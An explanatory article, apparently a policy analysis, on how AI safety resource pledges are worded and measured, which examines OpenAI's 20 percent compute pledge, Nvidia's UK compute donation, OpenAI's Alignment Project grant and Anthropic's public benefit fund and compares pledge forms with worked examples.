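# How to state AI safety resource pledges: fixed amounts, shares of resources, or shares of assessed need

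## What a pledge of safety resources has to specify

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers run, question and retrain AI models and look inside them, so they need computing capacity as well as salaries. AI companies, governments and charitable funders have promised to supply both. A pledge is a contributor's stated promise to provide resources for safety research over a given period. Some pledges are for a sum of money and some are for an amount of computing capacity, or "compute". Others are for a percentage, which is clear only if the pledge clearly defines what it is a percentage of.

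The value of a pledge depends on its wording. Two pledges can have the same value when signed and differ more than tenfold two years later, even if both are kept.

### What safety research does with compute

Testing is usually the cheapest use. A researcher gives a model a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, and scores the answers. Small models cost very little to test. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), each test of one model on one benchmark took less than an hour on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work. Large models cost more to test. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what people pay to run benchmarks, found that much of the recent progress in scores depended on costlier models, even though the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold each year. A tester who always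 has to examine the newest model may therefore benefit little from falling prices.

In alignment experiments, researchers try to train a model to do what its developers intend, or try to find out why it doesn't. Training takes more chips for longer. The experiments in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) ran on two of Nvidia's H100 chips at a time, sometimes with a third to check progress. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports roughly 4,200 GPU-hours for the experiments added after review, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. These are academic budgets, and nobody knows where the upper end lies. Cataloguing every concept that a large model represents internally might take more compute than the developer used to train it.

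Monitoring a model in public use is a running cost. The developer uses a second program, often another model, to check the first model's inputs and outputs for harmful requests or actions. The cost grows with the number of users and continues for as long as the product is sold.

### Why contributors pledge compute as well as money

Cash is more flexible than chips because it can pay wages as well as rent chips, but there may be no chips to rent. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis described a rush to secure GPUs in 2026 and a 40 percent rise in H100 rental prices. *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, from the trade outlet The Technology Express, reported that the one-year rental rate rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that short-notice rental capacity was sold out across all chip types. The shortage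 did not look temporary. In May 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimated that demand for model output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

A few companies also own most of the chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A university group or a government testing institute that wants a large block of chips will probably deal with one of these five, directly or through a reseller.

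The problem is different inside an AI company, which already has chips but whose safety team lacks a claim on them. Most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI, so the safety team waits in the same queue as the teams whose experiments make models more capable. Reserving a block of chip-hours for the safety team gets it compute sooner, which a bigger dollar budget may not do.

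### How to measure compute

A count of chips is the simplest measure but the least informative, because some chips are several times faster than others and a chip can sit idle. A count of chip-hours accounts for idle time but not for differences in speed. For example, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports one combined total of hours on two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the much newer GH200, although the GH200 does a good deal more work per hour.

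The usual remedy is to convert all chips into units of a reference chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Each Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's sales data, 147,645 of the older A100s count as only 46,554 H100-equivalents, a little under a third each. An H100-equivalent hour is the work that an H100 does in one hour, whichever chip does it.

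H100-hours can then be converted into operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Over the 3,600 seconds in an hour, one H100 can perform at most 7.1 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations, or half as many 16-bit operations. A pledge in "operations" that leaves out the number format is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two.

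All of these conversions are based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI concedes that real performance can differ from them. The difference can be large. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold, because memory and the links between chips also matter for that work. Monitoring consists of running models, so the H100-equivalent hour may be a poor measure of how much monitoring a set of chips can do, though it seems good enough for training experiments.

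Dollars are the one unit that covers everything a project buys. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), a study of how models can describe their own internal workings, used 180 to 220 A100-hours, plus about $300 of access to a commercial model to generate its training data. At Epoch's ratio, the chip time equals about 57 to 69 H100-equivalent hours, worth roughly $135 to $160 at $2.35 an hour. A sponsor who had pledged all the chip-hours this project needed would therefore have left about two thirds of the bill uncovered. The drawback of dollars is that the amount they buy changes, as the rental prices above show.

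### The four forms of pledge

N(t) is the assessed need in year t, an estimate of the resources required to meet a stated safety goal, made by an agreed body using an agreed method. p(t) is the price of one unit of compute in that year, and B(t) is the contributor's base, the quantity the contributor promises a percentage of. Almost every pledge takes one of four forms or combines them.

| Form | What the contributor promises | Units delivered in year t | Coverage in year t |
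|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-money pledge | a sum M, whatever it buys | M / p(t) | M / (p(t) · N(t)) |
| Fixed-quantity pledge | Q units, whatever they cost | Q | Q / N(t) |
| Share-of-resources pledge | a share s of its own resources | s · B(t) | s · B(t) / N(t) |
| Share-of-need pledge | a share a of the assessed need | a · N(t) | a |

Coverage, in the last column, is the resources delivered divided by the assessed need in the same period. A coverage of 1 means the contributor has delivered everything the assessment called for. When several contributors pledge, the numerator is their combined deliveries. Coverage measures only supply, so it can be 1 while the safety goal goes unmet if the assessors set the need too low or the researchers waste what they receive.

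The third row assumes that the base is compute. If a company instead promises a percentage of its budget or its stock, B(t) is a sum of money and has to be divided by the price of compute, so the delivery becomes s · B(t) / p(t).

To illustrate the formulas, suppose three labs together have 2,000 units of compute a year, where one unit is a million H100-equivalent hours. Lab A has 50 percent, Lab B 30 percent and Lab C 20 percent. An agreed body assesses the need for safety research at 100 units in year 0, and a unit costs $2 million, or $2 per H100-equivalent hour.

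| | Compute in year 0 | 5 percent of it | Value at $2 million a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 1,000 units | 50 units | $100 million |
| Lab B | 600 units | 30 units | $60 million |
| Lab C | 400 units | 20 units | $40 million |
| Together | 2,000 units | 100 units | $200 million |

Suppose the labs want to meet the need in full. They can promise $200 million, 100 units, 5 percent of their compute, or the whole of the assessed need. In year 0, all four promises deliver the same 100 units, and coverage is 1.

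The numbers are round but not absurd. The price lies between the two H100 rental rates of 2025 and 2026. A year has 8,760 hours, so 2,000 units equals about 228,000 H100s running continuously for a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, so the three invented labs together have roughly as much compute as OpenAI had during 2024. The need of 100 units is large by academic standards, enough for more than 20,000 projects of 4,200 hours each. The example leaves out salaries and assumes all money is spent on compute.

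### How fast the quantities move

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much as two years earlier. Suppose OpenAI had pledged 5 percent of its compute at the end of 2023, which was about 5,000 H100-equivalents. If the pledge were a share of the compute OpenAI had at any given time, it would have grown to about 87,000 by the end of 2025. If it were a fixed amount, it would still have been 5,000, or 0.3 percent of OpenAI's compute.

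AI compute has grown more slowly worldwide than at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the global stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold. Epoch AI estimates that the new capacity chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Growth also differs between contributors. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If two companies started with equal budgets, grew at those rates, and had pledged the same percentage of spending, their contributions would be in a ratio of 16 to 9 after two years.

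### Seven things to state

Anyone who drafts a pledge, or has to judge later whether a contributor kept it, needs an answer to each of the following.

1. The resource and its unit. "Compute" could mean chips, chip-hours or credit with a cloud company. For H100-equivalent hours the text should give the number format and say whether peak specifications or measured performance count.

2. The base, if the pledge is a percentage, with its date and scope. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge of 2023, for instance, referred to the compute that the company had secured up to then. Scope matters as much as the date. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, Epoch AI reports, so 5 percent of its research compute was only about 2.5 percent of the whole. The chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers are another doubtful case: Epoch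 AI thinks that counting them might raise OpenAI's total by around 25 percent. Chips on order or in a warehouse raise the same difficulty, since of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 perhaps 16 million were running, or 12 million if installation takes half a year.

3. The dates. A drafter should give the start, the end and the schedule in between. "100 units over four years" permits a contributor to deliver nothing until the last month, when the same hours may be a much smaller part of its capacity.

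4. The recipient, which could be the contributor's own safety team, outside researchers or a common fund. A company that pledges to itself keeps control of the work, and outsiders gain nothing they can use directly.

5. What counts. The line between safety research and ordinary product testing is the obvious difficulty, but even the hours of a plain research project are hard to pin down. In the original experiments of *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, preliminary and other unreported runs used about as much compute again as the main ones. The project behind *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* also paid for failed jobs and relaunches. A rule that credits only the runs in the published paper would miss half of the first bill and an unknown part of the second.

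6. The adjustment rule. It says what happens to the amount when prices, the contributor's size or the need itself changes, for example by tying a sum of money to a price index for compute. A drafter who wants no adjustment should write that down too, because the contributor and the recipient may otherwise each assume the rule that suits them.

7. The verifier, and the records that the verifier may see. Outsiders can check very little for themselves. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains, its analysts work from the electrical capacity that OpenAI has disclosed and infer the chips from the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. The resulting Epoch AI estimate for the end of 2025 has a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Five percent of that is anything from 63,000 to 109,000, and OpenAI is the only leading lab to have disclosed its capacity over time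 at all.

For Lab A in the example, a pledge that settles all seven could be quite short:

> In year 0, Lab A will provide 5 percent of its compute, measured in H100-equivalent hours at peak 8-bit speed. The base is every chip that Lab A owns or rents and has in operation during the year, whether for research or for customers. Lab A will deliver the compute to an outside testing institute, with a quarter of the expected total in each quarter and any remainder within a month of the year's end. All the institute's runs count, including failed ones, but Lab A's own pre-launch product tests do not. The percentage stays the same if chip prices change. An independent auditor with access to Lab A's job logs will certify the base and the delivery.

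## Reading the pledges made so far

AI companies' actual pledges leave far more open to interpretation than the draft for Lab A does. The clearest case is OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give 20 percent of its compute to safety. People have interpreted this promise differently, and the amount OpenAI owed by 2025 varies more than thirtyfold between interpretations.

### What OpenAI promised

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team with four years to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. A single sentence at the top of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team and promised "this effort" 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured to date. Further down, OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute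 we've secured to date over the next four years" to the alignment of superintelligence. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. It also wrote that the team's work was in addition to its existing work to make current products such as ChatGPT safer.

The pledge states a percentage, a date for the base, a period and a purpose, but it doesn't specify a unit, a delivery schedule or who would check the result. Several of its terms are also ambiguous.

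"Secured" is the hardest of these terms to interpret. It covers chips already running in a data centre, but arguably also capacity that a company has signed for and won't receive for two years. OpenAI's finance chief used the word in the wider sense when writing that securing world-class compute takes commitments made years in advance (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). For a company that triples in size every year, contracted capacity can easily be several times what is running.

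The wording is also ambiguous. "Over the next four years" can describe when OpenAI will dedicate the compute or when it will have secured it. "To date" should exclude future compute, but readers soon dropped those words. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20 percent of the compute power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could mean all the compute the company would have in that period. Even Leike, the team's co-leader, shortened the pledge, tweeting that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Anyone who read only that tweet would have expected OpenAI to dedicate a fifth of its compute, however large the company became.

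The pledge also mixes a stock with a flow. The compute a company has secured is a stock of chips, but researchers use chip-hours, which the chips produce for as long as they run. A fifth of the stock for four years means setting aside one chip in five until July 2027. But OpenAI could also take a fifth of the chip-hours its 2023 chips produce in one year and spread them over four years. The team would then get 5 percent of the chips' output each year, a quarter as much.

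In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quoted a source who said that nobody had ever set clear metrics for the 20 percent. The team never learned whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of it in the fourth.

### What the readings are worth

According to figures Friar published, OpenAI's compute was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. AI companies often describe the size of their data centres in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. The table applies each reading to these figures.

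| Reading of the pledge | Owed in 2023 | Owed in 2024 | Owed in 2025 | Share of OpenAI's 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 0.04 GW | 0.12 GW | 0.38 GW | 20 percent |
| 20 percent of the 2023 stock, every year | 0.04 GW | 0.04 GW | 0.04 GW | 2.1 percent |
| 5 percent of the 2023 stock, every year | 0.01 GW | 0.01 GW | 0.01 GW | 0.5 percent |
| 1 percent of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17 percent | 0.002 GW | 0.002 GW | 0.002 GW | 0.1 percent |

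In 2025, a rolling 20 percent is 38 times as large as a fixed 5 percent. Delaying delivery widens the gap. In the last row, OpenAI would have to deliver 0.034 GW in the fourth year to catch up, which is only 1.8 percent of what the company already had in 2025.

The 2.1 percent in the second row is probably the fairest summary of what the pledge, read literally, amounted to by 2025. It depends on reading "secured" as "in operation", taking a fifth of the stock in every year, and using Friar's 2023 figure for July 2023. Friar does not state whether her figures are averages or year-end values. If 0.2 GW was the value at the end of December, and compute was growing threefold a year, OpenAI would have had only about 0.12 GW in July. A fifth of that is 1.2 percent of the 2025 total. Counting contracted compute would raise the percentage. If OpenAI had already signed by July 2023 for everything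 it would run in 2024, the base would have been 0.6 GW, and a fifth of that would have been 6.3 percent of the 2025 total.

Power is also an imperfect measure of compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's chip estimates avoid that problem. A fifth of the 103,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2023 is about 20,600, or 5.3 percent of its stock a year later and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025. So a fixed fifth of the 2023 stock was between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute thirty months after the announcement, by both the power and the chip figures.

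The four-year totals are just as small. Running 20 percent of a 0.2 GW stock of chips for four years adds up to 0.16 gigawatt-years. OpenAI's 2025 data centres could supply that in 31 days, or in 8 days if the pledge means 5 percent a year. A company that has grown this fast can ignore such a pledge for three years and then meet it with a small share of its compute. The researchers would have gone without the compute for those three years, and supplying it later would not make up for the lost time.

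### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever had just left the company, and Leike resigned two days later, writing on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work then told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had in July 2023.

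Their account shows how a company can fail to keep a promise without anyone deciding to break it. OpenAI didn't set chips aside for the team. The team's compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and it got far less than the promised fifth. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published one notable paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source it had to give up more ambitious plans because it lacked chips.

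Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, and stopped working at OpenAI once Altman returned. Most of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse from then on because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. One source disagreed about the timing and said the team had been short of compute from the start. On either account, the 20 percent pledge served as an argument in budget meetings, and its force depended on the influence of the person making it.

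Kahn's account seems reliable for the Superalignment team. His sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike said much the same under his own name. Former employees at the time also risked losing their equity if they criticised the company, so they had good reason to keep quiet. The account does not cover OpenAI's other teams, and people who knew the Superalignment team's work would not necessarily know how much compute those teams were using for safety.

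### OpenAI's side

OpenAI has never conceded that it broke the promise. In the summer of 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about the company's safety practices. In the *Letter to OpenAI*, released by Senator Brian Schatz's office, they asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it wasn't, what percentage it was dedicating. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. He added that the company had always meant the compute for safety work across OpenAI, not just one team.

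Altman restated the promise the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as it had announced the previous July.

Altman's statement differs from OpenAI's announcement in three ways. He left out "secured to date", so he seems to promise a share of everything the company had in August 2024. On Friar's figures that would be 0.12 GW, three times a fifth of the 2023 stock. He also left out the four-year period, and he replaced the alignment of superintelligence with "safety efforts", a much wider category. The restated promise is therefore easier to meet, although it sounds larger.

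OpenAI has a fair point that the pledge did not promise all of the compute to the Superalignment team, since it wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. Its wider reading of the pledge's purpose is harder to defend, because in the same post it described the safety of ChatGPT and the prevention of misuse as existing work that the new effort would add to. If the company now counts that existing work towards the 20 percent, it can meet the pledge with compute it would have used anyway.

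The company's thinking about safety had also changed in a way that makes the compute harder to count. When Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded with a joint statement that emphasized rigorous testing of the models then in development more than theories about how to make future models safe. Such testing is especially hard to separate from ordinary product testing.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the pledge is read. If it owed the Superalignment team a fifth of its 2023 compute each year, Kahn's sources leave little doubt that it did. If it owed the team 5 percent a year, the answer is unclear, since a team can receive far less than 20 percent and still get 5. If it owed the compute to any safety work across the company, outsiders can't tell. And if it may deliver most of the compute in the final year, nobody can call the promise broken before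 July 2027. By then, a fifth of the 2023 stock will probably be such a small part of OpenAI's compute that the company could meet the pledge many times over with routine monitoring of its products.

A few more words in 2023 would have settled most of this:

> Each quarter from July 2023 to June 2027, OpenAI will give the Superalignment team 20 percent of the H100-equivalent hours that its base chips can deliver in a quarter at peak 8-bit speed. The base chips are the chips that OpenAI owned or rented and had in operation on 5 July 2023. The team decides how to use the hours. OpenAI will not count hours spent on safety tests of its current products towards the 20 percent.

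OpenAI would still have had to name an auditor. But the team could have cited a number each quarter, and a manager who refused its requests would have known that doing so put the company in breach. To make the promise grow with the company, OpenAI would only have had to define the base chips as those in operation at the start of each quarter, which would have raised the amount owed in 2025 from 0.04 GW to 0.38 GW.

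### Nvidia's compute for British researchers

In October 2026, Nvidia pledged a "compute donation valued at $250 million over five years" for research in the United Kingdom on the safety and security of AI agents. British researchers are to get $50 million worth of compute each year. Of the four forms set out earlier, this is a fixed-money pledge, because its size is set in dollars even though Nvidia will pay it in compute.

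Nvidia's yearly instalments improve on OpenAI's wording because Nvidia can't leave everything to the fifth year. But the amount of compute they buy depends on rental prices. In October 2025, when an H100 rented for $1.70 an hour, $50 million bought 29 million H100-hours, or about 3,400 chips running for a year. In March 2026, at $2.35 an hour, it bought 21 million hours, or about 2,400 chips. Researchers would have lost more than a quarter of their compute in five months even though Nvidia paid the full amount. If prices fall, they would get more compute.

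A pledge's stated value also depends on who values the resources. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*, like most short accounts of such gifts, describes the resources simply as "worth" the stated sum. But a chip-hour has several prices. A cloud company's list price can be well above what a large customer pays under a long contract, which in turn is above what it costs to run the chip. Nvidia will pay for access through its British cloud partners, which rent out Nvidia chips, but it has yet to choose the providers or agree on the commercial terms. Until it does, nobody can confidently convert $50 million into chip-hours. Some of the money may also come back to Nvidia when those partners buy more chips, in which case the donation costs the company less than its stated value.

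A recipient could protect itself with a minimum quantity of compute. For example, Nvidia could promise $50 million of compute a year, amounting to at least 20 million H100-equivalent hours. The minimum would have cost nothing extra at the March 2026 price, and it would keep the partners from charging the programme a list price that no other large customer pays.

Nvidia was more specific about the recipients. Most of the compute will go to the wider British safety and security research community, and an unstated share will go to three university groups. The British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab, led by the University of Oxford, develops ways for AI systems to learn and adapt alongside people. The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, led by University College London, explores new open-source AI architectures. Imperial College London will work on safety engineering and robotics. Some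 of this work could make AI systems safer, and some could just as well make them more capable. A lab that studies new architectures can hardly avoid capability spillover, which occurs when safety research also improves what AI systems can do. Nvidia has restricted the compute to "agentic safety and security research" but hasn't said who will decide whether a project qualifies.

The announcement ends with the legal notice that listed American companies attach to statements about the future. Nvidia includes the value, timing and delivery of the compute among the expectations that may turn out materially different. The notice is routine and doesn't suggest that Nvidia plans to back out. But the press release binds Nvidia to very little, so anyone who later wants to judge the pledge should look for the contracts with the cloud providers.

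At the March 2026 price, $50 million would rent 2,400 chips. That is a little under half of what OpenAI owed each year if its promise meant 5 percent of its 2023 stock, and about an eighth if it meant 20 percent.

### OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project

A plain gift of money avoids nearly all of these difficulties. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* commits $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment researchers outside the big labs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the fund, and Renaissance Philanthropy, a charity, helps administer the grant. The grant was worth about £5.6 million at the time, roughly a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. The rest comes from governments, philanthropists and other companies.

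OpenAI kept this promise if the fund received the money, and there is no percentage or base to dispute. Someone other than OpenAI also decides what counts as alignment research. OpenAI wrote that its money does not influence how the fund selects projects and only increases the number it can support in the current round, from a pool that experts have already reviewed. A company that pays into a fund on those terms can't steer the money towards work that helps its own products. Under the 20 percent pledge, by contrast, OpenAI contributed the resources, received them and judged what counted.

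The grant suits work that needs researchers more than compute. Projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million each, so OpenAI's share would pay for between 5 of the largest and 112 of the smallest. Some are in fields such as game theory and cryptography, where a researcher may need little more than a salary. OpenAI drew the same distinction, arguing that the labs are better placed to do research that needs their newest models and a lot of compute, while independent groups can try ideas that don't fit any one lab's plans.

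OpenAI's $7.5 million grant is small and paid only once. Spent entirely on compute at $2.35 per GPU-hour, it would rent about 360 H100s for one year. OpenAI has not promised more if the cost of alignment research or the number of good proposals doubles by the next round. A fixed sum is easy to verify because the contributor has little left to do after paying. That trade may be reasonable for a one-off grant, but it would not be for the main source of money in a field that has to keep up with fast-growing companies.

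### Anthropic's shares

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the fund would receive another 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline, if the board agrees.

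Anthropic's commitment of 5 percent of its stock isn't a safety pledge. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* quotes the company's examples of what the fund might do, which are large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. The effect of AI on jobs is a central concern. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, the company keeps its safety research in the business, outside the fund, because it regards that research as having commercial value as well as public benefit.

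A drafter might still want to copy the pledge's escalator for safety. Under a fixed 5 percent, the fund's wealth grows in proportion to the company's. With the extra shares it grows faster, so a company that does extremely well gives away a larger fraction of its equity. That would be attractive in a safety pledge if the risks from a company's systems grow with its value, which is plausible but far from certain.

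The wording doesn't specify how to count the steps. "Every 50 percent rise above a baseline" could mean steps of equal size (1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline, and so on) or steps that are each 50 percent above the one before (1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times, and so on). The table shows the fund's stake under both methods, assuming the board grants every increase and nothing dilutes the shares.

| Anthropic's value | Stake with equal steps | Stake with compounding steps |
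|---|---|---|
| At the baseline | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 2 times the baseline | 9 percent | 7 percent |
| 4 times the baseline | 17 percent | 11 percent |
| 10 times the baseline | 41 percent | 15 percent |

If a company quadruples in value, the fund would hold shares worth 68 percent of the baseline value with equal steps, or 44 percent with compounding steps. Anthropic is very unlikely to intend to give away 41 percent of itself, so compounding steps or a ceiling seem more likely. Business Today notes that Anthropic has not explained the baseline, how the milestones will be calculated, or whether the stake will have a limit. Anthropic has promised details in the coming months.

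The escalator is also optional, since the board may decline to grant the extra shares. An outsider can therefore hold Anthropic to the first 5 percent at most, and Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that even this needs stockholder approval. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so until it gives something away, the shares have only moved from the parent company to its subsidiary. A drafter who borrows this model would want a schedule for payments as well as for shares, because a fund can hold stock for decades without paying for any experiments.

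News reports also give a larger figure of roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares for public purposes. That total combines the fund, the founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their own wealth, and a programme in which the company matches employees' donations. Different people made these pledges, with separate terms and purposes, and any one of them can fail even if the others are kept.

### The pledges against the seven items

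None of the four pledges names an independent verifier, and only Anthropic's includes a rule for adjusting the amount. The grant to the Alignment Project does well in the table largely because a single cash payment has few terms to specify.

| Item | OpenAI's 20 percent (2023) | Nvidia's compute for the UK (2026) | OpenAI's Alignment Project grant | Anthropic's shares (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
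| Resource and unit | Partly: compute, with no unit | Partly: compute valued in dollars, with no price per hour | Stated: $7.5 million | Stated: shares in the company |
| Base | Partly: compute "secured to date", which may or may not include contracts | Not needed for a fixed sum | Not needed for a fixed sum | Partly: 5 percent of all shares, but the baseline value for increases is undisclosed |
| Dates | Partly: four years, with no schedule | Mostly: five years at $50 million a year, with no exact start | Stated: the current funding round | Not stated: no timetable for payments |
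| Recipient | Disputed: one team or the whole company | Partly: British researchers, with three groups named but no shares given | Stated: an independent fund | Stated: a subsidiary that Anthropic owns |
| What counts | Disputed: superintelligence alignment in 2023, all safety efforts in 2024 | Partly: agentic safety and security research, with no one named to decide | Stated: projects that pass the fund's own review | Partly: public benefit, with examples only; safety research stays outside the fund |
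| Adjustment rule | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, and of little use for a single payment | Partly: 2 percent more per 50 percent rise in value, if the board agrees |
| Verifier | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though the fund can confirm receipt | Not stated, though Anthropic plans to publish its own report |

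## Choosing the form of the pledge

If OpenAI's 20 percent pledge had grown with the company, it would have been almost ten times as large in 2025 as a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute. But a growing pledge can deliver far more compute than researchers can use, or cost so much that the contributor abandons it. The right form depends on which quantities are likely to change, and on whether the contributor or the researchers can better cope with those changes.

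### The four forms when conditions change

The three labs in the running example deliver 100 units in year 0 under any of the four promises. Each cell in the table gives a promise's coverage in a later year, followed by the labs' combined cost, which is the units delivered times the price at the time. Anything a row doesn't mention stays at its year-0 level: 2,000 units of compute, a need of 100 units and a price of $2 million a unit.

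| Change since year 0 | $200 million | 100 units | 5 percent of compute | All of the assessed need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price halves | 200%, $200m | 100%, $100m | 100%, $100m | 100%, $100m |
| Price doubles | 50%, $200m | 100%, $400m | 100%, $400m | 100%, $400m |
| Need triples | 33%, $200m | 33%, $200m | 33%, $200m | 100%, $600m |
| Compute grows eightfold, need triples, price halves | 67%, $200m | 33%, $100m | 267%, $800m | 100%, $300m |
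| Need grows tenfold, compute doubles | 10%, $200m | 10%, $200m | 20%, $400m | 100%, $2,000m |

The fixed-money pledge always costs the labs $200 million, so the researchers bear all the price risk. If the price of compute doubles, they can do half the work, and if it halves, they have twice the compute the assessors asked for.

The fixed-quantity pledge puts the price risk on the labs, which pay anything from $100 million to $400 million for the same 100 units. It also works poorly when the industry grows. If the labs have eight times the compute at half the price, they could easily do more, but they owe only 0.6 percent of their compute, which covers a third of the need, and they pay half of what they paid in year 0. An eightfold rise is plausible, since OpenAI reports that its compute grew more than ninefold between 2023 and 2025.

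In the same conditions, the share-of-resources pledge delivers 800 units when the assessors asked for 300. If safety researchers can't use the extra 500 units, managers will be tempted to fill them with product work and call it safety. When the need grows faster than the labs, the pledge delivers too little, covering only a fifth of the need in the last row. Its advantage is that a lab can always meet it, because it never takes more than a twentieth of the lab's compute.

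The share-of-need pledge scores 100 percent throughout the table, but only because the table assumes that the assessed need is known and correct. Unlike the other three forms, it requires an assessor whom everyone trusts. It also has no natural limit, so if the need grows tenfold, the labs owe $2 billion a year and a quarter of their compute, and a lab may well dispute the assessment instead of contributing its share. But if compute grows eightfold, the labs can meet the need in full with 1.9 percent of their compute, so a lab that expects to grow quickly might prefer this form to a flat 5 percent.

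If a credible assessment of need exists, pledging a share of the assessed need, with some limit on the cost, is probably the best choice. Otherwise, the drafter has to choose between a fixed amount and a percentage of something that might change with the need.

### When a percentage beats a fixed amount

A pledge of fixed amounts can increase over time. If the labs expect the need to triple by year 3, they can promise 100 units in year 0 and 300 in year 3. A schedule like this covers all the growth that the drafters foresee, so the case for a percentage depends on changes they don't foresee. A percentage helps if the labs have more compute than expected in the same years that the need is higher than expected.

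This can be made exact. Let N be the need in some future year and X the compute that the percentage will yield in that year. Nobody knows either when the labs sign. Suppose the drafters set both promises to match the expected need, so that the fixed amount, X and N all have the same mean, μ. The standard deviations σ_X and σ_N measure how uncertain X and N are, and the correlation ρ measures how closely they move together. The average squared gap between delivery and need is then:

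- for the fixed amount, E[(μ − N)²] = σ_N²
- for the percentage, E[(X − N)²] = σ_X² + σ_N² − 2ρσ_Xσ_N

The percentage has the smaller gap if σ_X² is less than 2ρσ_Xσ_N, or

ρ > σ_X / (2σ_N)

A percentage is better than a fixed amount only if the correlation between X and N exceeds half the ratio of X's standard deviation to N's. This is because a percentage adds the uncertainty of the base to the pledge, which only the correlation can offset. If X and N are equally uncertain, the correlation has to be above 0.5. If X is more than twice as uncertain as N, the fixed amount is always better, because a correlation can't exceed 1.

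The labs can also index the pledge in part. They promise μ + b(X − μ), where b = 0 gives the fixed amount and b = 1 the full percentage. The average squared gap becomes b²σ_X² + σ_N² − 2bρσ_Xσ_N, which is smallest when

b = ρσ_N / σ_X

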